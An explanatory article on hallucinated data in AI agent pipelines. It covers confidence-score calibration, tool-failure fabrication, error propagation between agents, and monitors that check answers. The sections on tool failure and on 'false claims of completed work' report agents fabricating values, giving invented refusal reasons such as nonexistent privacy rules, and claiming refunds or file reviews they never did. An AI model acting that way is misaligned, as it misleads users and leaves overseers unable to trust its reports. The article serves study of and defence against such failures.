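# Hallucinated data in AI agent pipelines, and why confidence scores often mislead

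## What hallucinated data and confidence scores are

Hallucinated data are values, records or citations that an AI system reports as fact although they are false or nothing available to the system supports them. They cause the most trouble where software passes output along without a person reading it, because a made-up figure in a database looks the same as one read from a document. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score to their output, a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to give the chance that the output is correct. The score is supposed to warn recipients of possible errors, but it often fails to.

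*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates how a chain of AI programs that reports on a company's costs can go wrong. One program extracts the cost of goods sold from Boeing's annual filing, but gives $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next calculates an 8.3% rise from the year before, and another writes a short report that mentions "significant cost headwinds". A reviewing program, which has no access to the filing, approves the text. In the systems the paper describes, each program receives only the previous program's text, with no record of where a figure came from and no confidence score. The example can be extended with a non-AI program that stores the result in a database with the entry "confidence 0.95". That entry is not in the paper, but it would be ordinary, because commercial document-reading products supply such scores.

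The meaning of a 0.95 confidence score depends on the supplier. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, part of the documentation for a service that reads forms and invoices, explains a field score of 0.95 as "likely correct 19 out of 20 times". On that reading, a thousand records with this score contain about fifty errors. Ragsdale's *Introducing Confidence Scores* describes a similar product from LandingAI and warns that its score "is not a probability of correctness". In that product, a score of 0.80 means only that a value is less certain than one scored 0.95, and the number of errors among a thousand records at 0.95 is unknown until somebody checks a sample. Ragsdale nevertheless recommends 0.95 as a starting threshold. A developer who keeps scores from both products in one database column is mixing two different quantities.

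People and programs both act on confidence scores. In Ragsdale's example, a mortgage lender's software compares every score in an application with 0.95. If all of them clear that threshold, the application moves on without anyone reading it. If some do not, a reviewer sees only those passages. The reviewer would therefore miss a false income figure with a score of 0.97, even in an application sent to review for another reason. The lender also keeps the scores for its compliance team, which may consult them long afterwards when a customer or regulator questions a decision.

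### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the text so far. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. Tools are other programs, such as a database, a web search or a calculator. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations on one task.

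*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) breaks a tool call into its parts. The model receives a user's query, such as a request for a bank balance, and a description of the tools it may use. It selects a tool and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, here the account number. The tool runs and returns its output, the payload. The model then writes its response by predicting text from the query, the call and the payload. The payload makes the right balance very likely to appear in the response, but nothing in the procedure forces the balance in the response to match the one in the payload. When the payload contains no usable balance, the model can still write a sentence that states one.

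A pipeline is a chain of steps, programs or agents in which each one's output is the next one's input. A handoff is the point at which output passes from one to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, for the case in which control of a conversation moves to a specialist agent. It contrasts this with a manager agent that calls a specialist as a tool and keeps control of the reply. The contrast matters little for tracing false data, because the manager still receives the specialist's output, which is a handoff in the wider sense. A downstream system is any program, agent, database or person that receives and uses the output.

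### Hallucination and fabrication

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". When OpenAI researchers asked a chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates for the colleague's birthday. A wider definition suits pipelines better: a hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact even though it is false or nothing available to the model supports it. This includes values that are right only by luck, which are as much of a concern for a receiving program as false ones.

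Fabrication is the narrower case in which an agent asserts a specific value that it did not obtain from its tools or sources. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) give a subtle example in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. An agent had to total a company's revenue, but its tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added up those rows and reported 32000.00 as the total "across all rows", when the correct answer was $48,750. The sum was right for the rows the agent had, but the agent presented it as the total for all of them, which it had never obtained. Kaynar and colleagues point out that the run looks successful to a downstream consumer.

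Agents can make up more than numbers. *Agent-Diff*, a 2026 test of agents on office software, has separate categories for invented identifiers and timestamps, false claims that a task is complete, and actions the agent reports but never took. A pipeline can act on any of these, for example when the next program looks for a file that the agent reported creating but never did.

Studies use these terms differently, which affects how their figures compare. Sethi and colleagues describe a tool that returns the garbled value "#Zx!!" instead of a balance. They count it as fabrication if the model answers $4,182.30, but also if it relays "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning. Their fabrication rates therefore include responses in which the model invented nothing but failed to flag unusable data.

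A fabricated value also differs from one that an agent copied faithfully from a source that was wrong. Suppose the company's filing contains a misprint and the agent copies it exactly. Whether this is a hallucination depends on what the value is compared with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every use of the term rests on three choices, which authors often leave unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The copied misprint is correct if the standard is the filing, but false if the standard is the company's actual costs. It is not a fabrication in either case, since the agent did obtain the value. The two errors need different remedies, because comparing the output with the filing would expose the $71.2 billion in the Boeing example but not the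 misprint.

An agent in a pipeline can also produce a false number by working correctly on bad input. The $71.2 billion is a hallucination when the extracting agent produces it, but if another agent correctly computes a percentage from it, someone who inspected only that second agent's input and output would find no fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working agent system, found bad input in all four of its documented fabrication incidents. The surrounding software had put error logs, outdated alerts or unlabelled summaries into the text that the model worked from. Four incidents in one system are too few to give a general rate, but they are reason enough to check what a model received before attributing an error to the model.

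### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two separate ways to judge a confidence score. Scores are well calibrated if, at each confidence level, the share of correct outputs matches that level. For example, if a system gives many outputs 80% confidence, 80% of them should be correct. Calibration describes groups of outputs, so a single record cannot confirm or refute it. The common fault is overconfidence, where average confidence is higher than the share of correct outputs. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

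Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. It does not depend on whether the scores are accurate as percentages. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that poor calibration leads people to rely on an agent too much or check it needlessly, while discrimination lets them set a threshold for accepting its work.

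If 700 of 1,000 extracted cost figures are right, a system that gives every figure a confidence score of 70% is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't help a reviewer decide which records to check. A reviewer with time for 100 records will find about 30 errors, the same as by picking records at random. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) state in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score equal to the overall success rate is always calibrated and never informative. A second system might give 99% to each of the 700 right figures and 98% to each of the 300 wrong ones. Its average confidence is 98.7%, almost 29 points too high, but it ranks every right figure above every wrong one, so a reviewer who starts from the lowest scores will find all 300 errors in the first 300 records.

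The lender's threshold of 0.95 would handle both systems badly. It would send all 1,000 of the figures scored at 70% to a reviewer. It would send none of the figures scored at 98% or 99%, so 300 errors would enter the database. The second system's scores can be repaired because they are well ranked. A threshold between 98% and 99% would completely separate the correct figures from the wrong ones, though someone would first have to check enough records to find it. Rescaling the scores would also work, because, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes, any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the ranking unchanged. No rescaling can separate the first system's correct figures from its errors, because they all have the same score.

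Scores close to the constant one also occur in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several confidence scores for small Qwen2.5 models, including the confidence a model stated when asked and the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, stated confidence had the smaller calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070. This was mostly because it stayed near the overall success rate: after calibration, it never rose above 0.50 in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer who compared the two on calibration error alone would have chosen the less useful score. The result would need to be tested again on large models, but calibration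 error can favor a nearly constant score whatever the model's size.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates confidence scores only by how well they rank answers, because a model's self-reported percentages are often on the wrong scale. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a good result doesn't show that answers scored 0.95 are correct 19 times out of 20.

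### What a score refers to

Even a calibrated and discriminating score can mislead a reader who misunderstands which event it refers to. In an agent pipeline, a score of 0.95 may be the estimated probability that a value is right, that a step succeeded, or that the whole task will succeed.

Scores for single values come in several kinds. Microsoft gives separate scores for words, fields, table cells, rows and whole tables. A word score concerns whether the service read the characters correctly. For custom models, a field score concerns the value's position on the page, so a high one could go with a misread digit, and Microsoft advises looking at both scores. A later version of the service, dated 30 November 2024, includes the word scores in the field score, so the meaning of a field score can change after an upgrade. A correct cell in a row with other mistakes should have a high score, while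 the row should have a low one.

A step can succeed while the value it produces is false. The agent that computed Boeing's 8.3% rise, for example, may have done the division correctly. A task can also succeed after one of its steps fails, as when an agent retries a failed database call. And a report can be wrong even if every figure in it is right, for instance because the writing agent blamed supply chain disruptions that the filing never mentions. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for steps and for whole trajectories, and show that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated trajectory. They add that step-level success is a matter of definition, since whether a step met its goal may depend on what happens later.

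Handoffs make these events easy to confuse. The extracting agent's 0.95 may have been a sound estimate that it had copied one figure correctly. Once a program stores that number beside the finished report, a reader will naturally take it as confidence in the whole report. Recording "0.95 that this figure matches the filing" would prevent the mistake, but a database field called "confidence" holds only the number.

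Two questions remain about the $71.2 billion figure, which is not in the filing. How does it get past a calculation, a written report and a review, and when would a confidence score catch it? A score can catch it only if it applies to that figure and is lower than the scores of the correct figures around it.

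## How an agent comes to report data it never obtained

An agent can report a value it never obtained either by answering from memory without looking anything up, or by calling a tool, getting nothing usable back and answering anyway. The two cases need different remedies, and although the answer may read the same in both, the run log shows whether the agent called a tool.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) classifies the failures of agents. One category covers agents that use no tool and rely only on memory, meaning what the model absorbed in training. Another covers agents that misread the results, errors or status that a tool returned. Training can teach a model the boiling point of water but not today's balance in a private account, so a model that states a balance without looking it up is guessing, which training tends to reward. A developer can prevent much of this guessing by forcing the agent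 to call a tool before it answers, but the answer then depends on what the tool returns.

### From a failed call to an answer

Suppose a customer asks for a bank balance. The agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly, but the tool cannot return the balance, perhaps because its database is down. The model still receives a payload, usually with a status, such as "error" or "ok", and a field for the data. Sethi and colleagues call a failure signalled if the status reports it. In an unsignalled failure, the status indicates success even though the data are missing, garbled or otherwise useless. The model must then either report the failure or state a balance anyway, and in the basic design no separate component makes that choice for it.

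Sethi and colleagues sort the possible replies under four labels:

- An honest report withholds the balance and explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal also withholds it but gives an invented reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", although the agent has a tool for exactly that.
- A hedged reply gives a value with a warning that it may be wrong.
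- A fabrication gives a value with no warning.

Their main measure, the dishonest rate, is the share of replies that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

The test had 1,024 items, split evenly across eight kinds of failure and 16 internal systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. All the accounts and patients were fictional, so the model could not answer from memory. The software forced the model to call the tool and returned the same useless payload on every retry. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, with a short prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The main results use only 688 items, because the other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, which made some refusals truthful. On the 688 items, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. Results varied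 a lot between the 16 systems, and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%.

The dishonest rate depended mostly on what the tool returned. Each row below covers 86 items.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
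| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model gave no dishonest replies in the 172 tries where the tool signalled an error. Under a neutral prompt, with no instruction about tool output, about 1% of its replies were dishonest. The rates were highest when other text appeared in place of the value. The study counts relaying that text as fabrication, so the 45.3% may include many replies that gave the balance as "[REDACTED]". A program might store that text as a balance, though few people would mistake it for one.

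A second Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the labels. In a check of only 30 replies, its labels matched those of a single human annotator on 94.4% of the in-scope replies. Three other small or mid-sized models also fabricated more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's value than when the prompt was neutral.

Empty results are the hardest to judge. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models payloads with a success code but no usable data, and classed 56.6% of 396 valid replies as fabrication, including replies such as "no transactions found". But a working database also returns an empty list when there are no transactions, and the model cannot tell from the payload which case it is seeing. Tools that return the same response in both cases are therefore partly at fault. Sethi and colleagues also count missing data reported as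 "none", yet their rate for empty results was only 8.1%, so these rates depend heavily on the model, the exact payload and the grader.

Singh also tested what makes models give false explanations. When the system prompt told them to prioritize user privacy and data security, replies that blamed a nonexistent restriction rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 concerned a tool for fetching medical records. An operator who read such a refusal would think a privacy rule had blocked the request and would have no reason to look for a broken database connection.

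### Silent ingestion

A cut-off response caused little trouble in the test by Sethi and colleagues because the requested value was visibly missing. Incomplete data are much more dangerous when the agent can still compute something from them. Kaynar and colleagues studied this with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. In every task, agents could still reach the right answer by another route.

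The agents were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often, in 5.5% of runs, and the smaller Llama most often, in 25.9%. Skill at recovering did not guarantee honesty, since Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the runs by comparing each final answer with the known correct one. This is a fairly simple judgement, and another model gave the same grade on 94% of a sample of runs.

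The kind of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, but in only 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied permission to read a file. A permission error doesn't look like data, and 78.1% of those runs ended in an honest failure. The revenue total of 32,000, reported in place of 48,750, came from a partial-data fault in which the tool returned half of the rows, well formed and without an error. Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying the call or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them.

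The 38.3% is probably too low for agents that received partial data, because it includes runs where this fault changed nothing. That happened in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired, for instance because the result already had only one row.

To check that the payload's content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and varied only the payload. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. The message lowered the rate from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for the smaller Llama, so a clear error message is not enough for every model.

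Among runs with lasting faults, agents fabricated less often when they retried more, the opposite of what we would expect if repeated failures pushed them to fabricate. The fabrication rate was 20.7% where the agent retried a visibly failing call at most once, 11.9% after two retries and 7.0% after three or more. But these retry counts leave out calls that return bad data without an error. Runs with partial data therefore land in the low-retry group almost regardless of what the agent does, and they raise that group's rate. Where the tool denied access outright, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% at every retry count. Retrying seems to be more a sign that the agent has noticed a problem than a protection in itself. Agents rarely noticed partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

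Writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that it never obtained the data. When Kaynar and colleagues had agents choose each action without this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures.

Newer models also accept faulty data. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalog met two or three conditions. The catalog's interface had faults. For example, it could ignore one condition and return a count that was too high, with a success status. With these faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of runs, and its sister models Terra and Luna did so in 62.3% and 59.0%. When the interface worked correctly,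 Sol was right 98.6% of the time.

The agents did obtain these wrong counts from their tool, so the counts are not fabrications in the sense used here. They are still silent ingestion, and nobody could detect the error from the response alone. Dip and colleagues found similar faults outside the laboratory. They sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them failed silently on at least one request. In the worst case, a database ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

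All the fabrication rates above come from runs in which researchers broke something on purpose. They don't measure how often systems in actual use fabricate data, which also depends on how often tools fail. If one run in fifty hit a fault like those Kaynar and colleagues introduced, and the agent fabricated in 17.3% of those runs, about one run in 290 would give a false answer.

### Remedies for tool failure

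Sethi and colleagues searched the prompts supplied with nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents, for instructions that might prevent fabrication. None of the prompts included instructions for handling a failed or useless tool response. In tests of three frameworks' prompts, the dishonest rate was 24.67% for CrewAI, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 12.06% for smolagents. The comparison is rough because the test procedures differed somewhat, but the highest rate came with the prompt that contained the firmest demand for a final answer.

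Their remedy is a short addition to the prompt that requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87% (from 97 to 6 of 688 replies). Two other instructions told the model to check the payload but gave it no failure status to declare, and the rates with those were 4.51% and 6.54%. The prompt seems to need both a reminder to check and a permitted alternative to answering. The status line also worked in the three frameworks, though less completely. On half of the systems, it reduced CrewAI's rate from 28.29% to 6.09%.

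A receiving program can read the flag without any AI. More than 99% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, and almost half of those that left out the flag were fabrications, so a program could reject both. But every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so the results don't show how often the flag would lead a model to throw away a good value.

The flag also depends on the model recognizing that a payload is bad. Kaynar and colleagues added a clause to their prompt telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. When permission was denied, the clause reduced fabrication from 15% to 6%. When the data were partial, the rate was 40% with the clause and 38% without it, because an agent that believes its data are complete has no reason to report a gap. Better error messages from tools have a similar limit, because a search tool cannot detect that it has failed,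 as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out.

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks answers against tool outputs. It uses a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which watches the run once an error has appeared and can send the agent a correction. Before the final answer goes out, it must pass a series of checks:

1. Ordinary code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs.
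2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection under the first check, since a correct total need not appear in a tool output.
4. The second model checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

An answer that fails goes back to the agent, which may revise it once. With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4%. An early version of the monitor only asked a model whether the answer was a fabrication, and rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's advice during the run, which would make the monitor less useful for an agent that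 is already strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. The checks on the final answer don't help much either. In the revenue example, adding up the rows the agent received gives 32,000 again, so the false total would pass.

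Catching such an error takes information that the agent does not have. Dip and colleagues get it by sending extra queries to the same tool, which can reveal an error even when no one knows the right answer. Suppose a catalog holds 100 samples from 2024, 30 of them from the liver. The counts of liver and non-liver samples from 2024 must add up to the total for that year. If the interface ignores the condition on tissue, it returns 100 for both counts, and they add up to 200 instead of 100.

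The agents often ignored this evidence. Among seven models with downloadable weights, a warning that the count had failed the check reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 70.1%, even though the models' average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 on runs without a fault. Allowing them to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, with large differences between models. The warning alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Terra and Luna were still wrong in more than half of the runs.

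The most reliable method was to have the software that runs the tool calls withhold any count that failed the check, rather than let the model decide whether to use it. With this method, the seven models gave wrong answers in 1.7% of runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models in 0.5%. However, users mostly get no number when the tool is faulty. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, which Dip and colleagues wrote after they had finished the method, 24.5% of answers were still wrong.

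### False claims of completed work

Agents also misreport their own actions. An airline's agent may tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 published runs of a customer-service simulation. Software checks each run by comparing the final state of the database with what the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs.

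The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its written reasoning, that model tended to conclude that the requested action must have worked, without checking. Reasoning protected the agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study, but it evidently helps only when the agent uses it to question what it has received. Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks involved false claims, compared with only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. This supports independent checks only tentatively, because Advani cautions that telecom was the only such setting and may differ in other ways.

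Asking another model to review the run did not solve the problem. Advani tested five models as judges and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier trained on the frequency of words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Flagging the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious for human review caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did worse when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks, so a company would need labelled examples from its own work.

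Recent results for coding agents vary widely. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 leading agents to review sets of files and compared their reports with the logs. In two-thirds of the runs the agent did not open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user, so roughly half of all runs ended with a misleading report. In these runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

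Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a far lower figure. In 0.18% of training episodes, an automated classifier flagged a final report that contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and most of the tasks were probably unlike a long file review. The figures are therefore better evidence that the rate fell between models than of how often users encounter false reports.

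An agent makes fewer false claims if it has to look at its finished work before calling it done. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, to design mechanical parts by writing code, then measured the parts with software rather than having a model judge them. When the models wrote the code in one go, they declared the part finished in 98% of 156 attempts. In 14.1% of attempts, the part was a valid solid with at least one wrong property, such as a misplaced hole. This fell to 3.2% when the software blocked agents from declaring a part finished until they had seen measurements of its final version. Agents that received the same measurements but could declare a part finished before seeing those of the final version still made such false claims in 9% of 156 attempts, so the measurements alone did not account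 for the improvement.

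## How a false value changes as it passes from one step to the next

A false figure, such as the $71.2 billion that an agent gave for Boeing's cost of goods sold, changes form as other agents work on it. Singh and Pawar describe four forms: a raw fact, a derived value, part of a narrative and finally an approved conclusion, which they call "invisible". With each change, a checker needs more information to find the error but usually has less.

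| Form | In the Boeing example | What would expose the error | What the next agent may no longer have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figure | Costs were $71.2 billion | The matching line of the filing | The place in the filing where the figure should be |
| Derived value | Costs rose 8.3% | The correct figures for both years | The two amounts behind the percentage |
| Sentence in a report | "Significant cost headwinds" from supply chain disruptions | The correct figures, plus evidence about the cause | Any exact number to compare |
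| Approved conclusion | A reviewer praises the "sound reasoning" | All of the above | Any sign that nobody opened the filing |

A wrong amount can also lead to a wrong claim about the direction of change. If an 8.3% rise brought costs to the false figure of $71.2 billion, they were about $65.7 billion the year before, and the true figure of $63.1 billion would be a fall of 4.0%. On these numbers, the writer is explaining an increase that never happened. Anyone who has only the percentage cannot recover the two amounts, because countless pairs give 8.3%.

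Whether the original claim survives these changes depends on what the writer keeps, although Singh and Pawar argue that the changes destroy it. In their example, the finished sentence still contains both the 8.3% and the $71.2 billion, so a reviewer with the filing could catch the error quickly. A reviewer without the filing can check only whether the report is internally consistent.

### How detection falls from stage to stage

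Singh and Pawar measured the effect by having four GPT-4o-mini agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) answer 140 questions about company filings. After the researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The 12.8% Boeing error is slightly smaller than the dollar errors in the test.

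Two checkers then examined the text at every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any reference answers, while ordinary code compared the numbers with the right answers, including the researcher's text from before the change.

| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by code with the answers | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
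| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the drop in detection came when the analyst turned figures into calculations, and the reviewer made little difference. In the final text, both checkers missed 82 of the errors (23.7%). A stronger judge helps at the start, where detection on the researcher's text ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. But all the judges detected false percentages more often than false dollar amounts, because a wrong amount for a large company can be plausible.

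The judges' detection rates are given without a false-alarm rate, and a judge that flagged every number would score 100%. The rates also count all 346 errors at every stage, whether or not the false number was still in the text. In a later run of the pipeline with another model and no checks, 39.3% of the false numbers had disappeared by the end, so some of the 82 undetected errors may be numbers that the writer left out. Leaving out a false number can still do harm, since a report can drop the $71.2 billion figure but keep the "cost headwinds" conclusion drawn from it.

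Error counts can also be too high. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a test in which three agents planned a trip and researchers had planted errors, such as the wrong destination. The judge had marked agents as hallucinating when they reported a teammate's error. Similarly, if a reviewer writes that $71.2 billion looks wrong, a program that searches only for the number would count the error as still present.

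### Checks at handoffs

Singh and Pawar next ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions: with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was again ordinary code that had the right answers. At a handoff, it marked false numbers and attached corrections for the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Checks at handoffs |
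|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't establish this, because no agent came after the end check to correct the errors it detected. The check therefore couldn't change the report, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% can only be chance variation between runs. A fair test would let the end check send the report back for repair. In the first experiment, the code found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, compared with 76.9% for the three handoff checks together in this one. The models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an end check that could send the report back would have removed many of the errors.

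Early checks probably still have an advantage, because a correction that arrives after the analyst has finished means redoing both the percentage and the sentence. But the experiment cannot show how much of the 42-point gap comes from timing and how much from the ability to repair errors.

The same reasoning applies to the quality scores, which measured internal consistency. The end check could not have improved the reports, so the 0.28-point difference between the first two columns is also noise. The handoff checks lowered the score by 0.51 points in one comparison and 0.23 in the other. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false number was removed but the next agent did not pick up the right one, which left a gap in the report. Such gaps lower a consistency score, which does not measure the gain in accuracy.

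The checks also had the unusual advantage of near-perfect reference values, and largely because of this, only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. In ordinary use, the check would have to find the right line of the filing itself, and could pick the wrong year or unit. *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a simpler step at the same point in the pipeline, a request to verify the source value before the next agent uses it.

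### Why the escape rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which the chance that an error moves on depends only on its current form. The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the escape rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives the predicted share that gets past all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

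But the checks together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the prediction. Each check's rate is a share of all 346 errors. Multiplying would work if the second rate covered only the errors the first check missed, and the third only those the first two missed. The second check mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. The first check missed 24.6% of the errors, and the other two caught only about one in sixteen of those.

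The three checks have overlapping misses because they use the same code and the same answers. If the code cannot match "71200" in a table of millions with "$71.2 billion" in a sentence, it may well fail at every handoff. Singh and Pawar attribute missed errors to rounding and changes of unit. A second check is worth more if it works differently from the first, for instance by recalculating the percentage from the filing.

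The 89.3% is also a poor guide to how well a check works on prose. By the time the third check ran, the first two had acted on most of the errors, and only 24.6% of the false numbers remained in the writer's text. Without earlier checks, similar code found 65.0% of the errors at that stage. Singh and Pawar's advice to put the first check right after extraction is sound, since that check caught almost everything that all three caught, but their claim that errors in prose are nearly beyond recovery is too strong.

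### When errors shrink

Errors do not always persist or grow from one step to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, using both its similarity to reference facts and a model's judgement. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claim scores, and higher is worse. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

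The paper describes such changes with an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = α*h*ᵢ₋₁ + δ + noise

Here *h*ᵢ is the score of agent *i*, α is the proportion of the previous agent's score that carries over, and δ is what the question itself adds, for example by being vague. If α is between 0 and 1, the score moves towards δ/(1 − α). Suppose α is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the first agent scores 0.40. The next agents score 0.30, 0.25 and so on towards 0.20, and adding more agents won't bring the score below that. If α is above 1, the errors grow instead.

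Jamshidi and colleagues never estimate α, so their model shows only what could happen. Their averages do not fit it well either. The published figures imply that the second agent in the three-agent chains scored about 0.352. The second drop (0.079) was therefore larger than the first (0.071), whereas a steady α below 1 would make each drop smaller than the last. A likely reason is that the agents were different models, with GPT-5.3 always first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Part of the decline may reflect how Llama writes rather than the effect of revision.

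Another test ran the three models in every possible order. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 as the first agent, so it seems to make fewer unsupported claims when it revises than when it starts from nothing. The paper also announces tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but reports no results for them.

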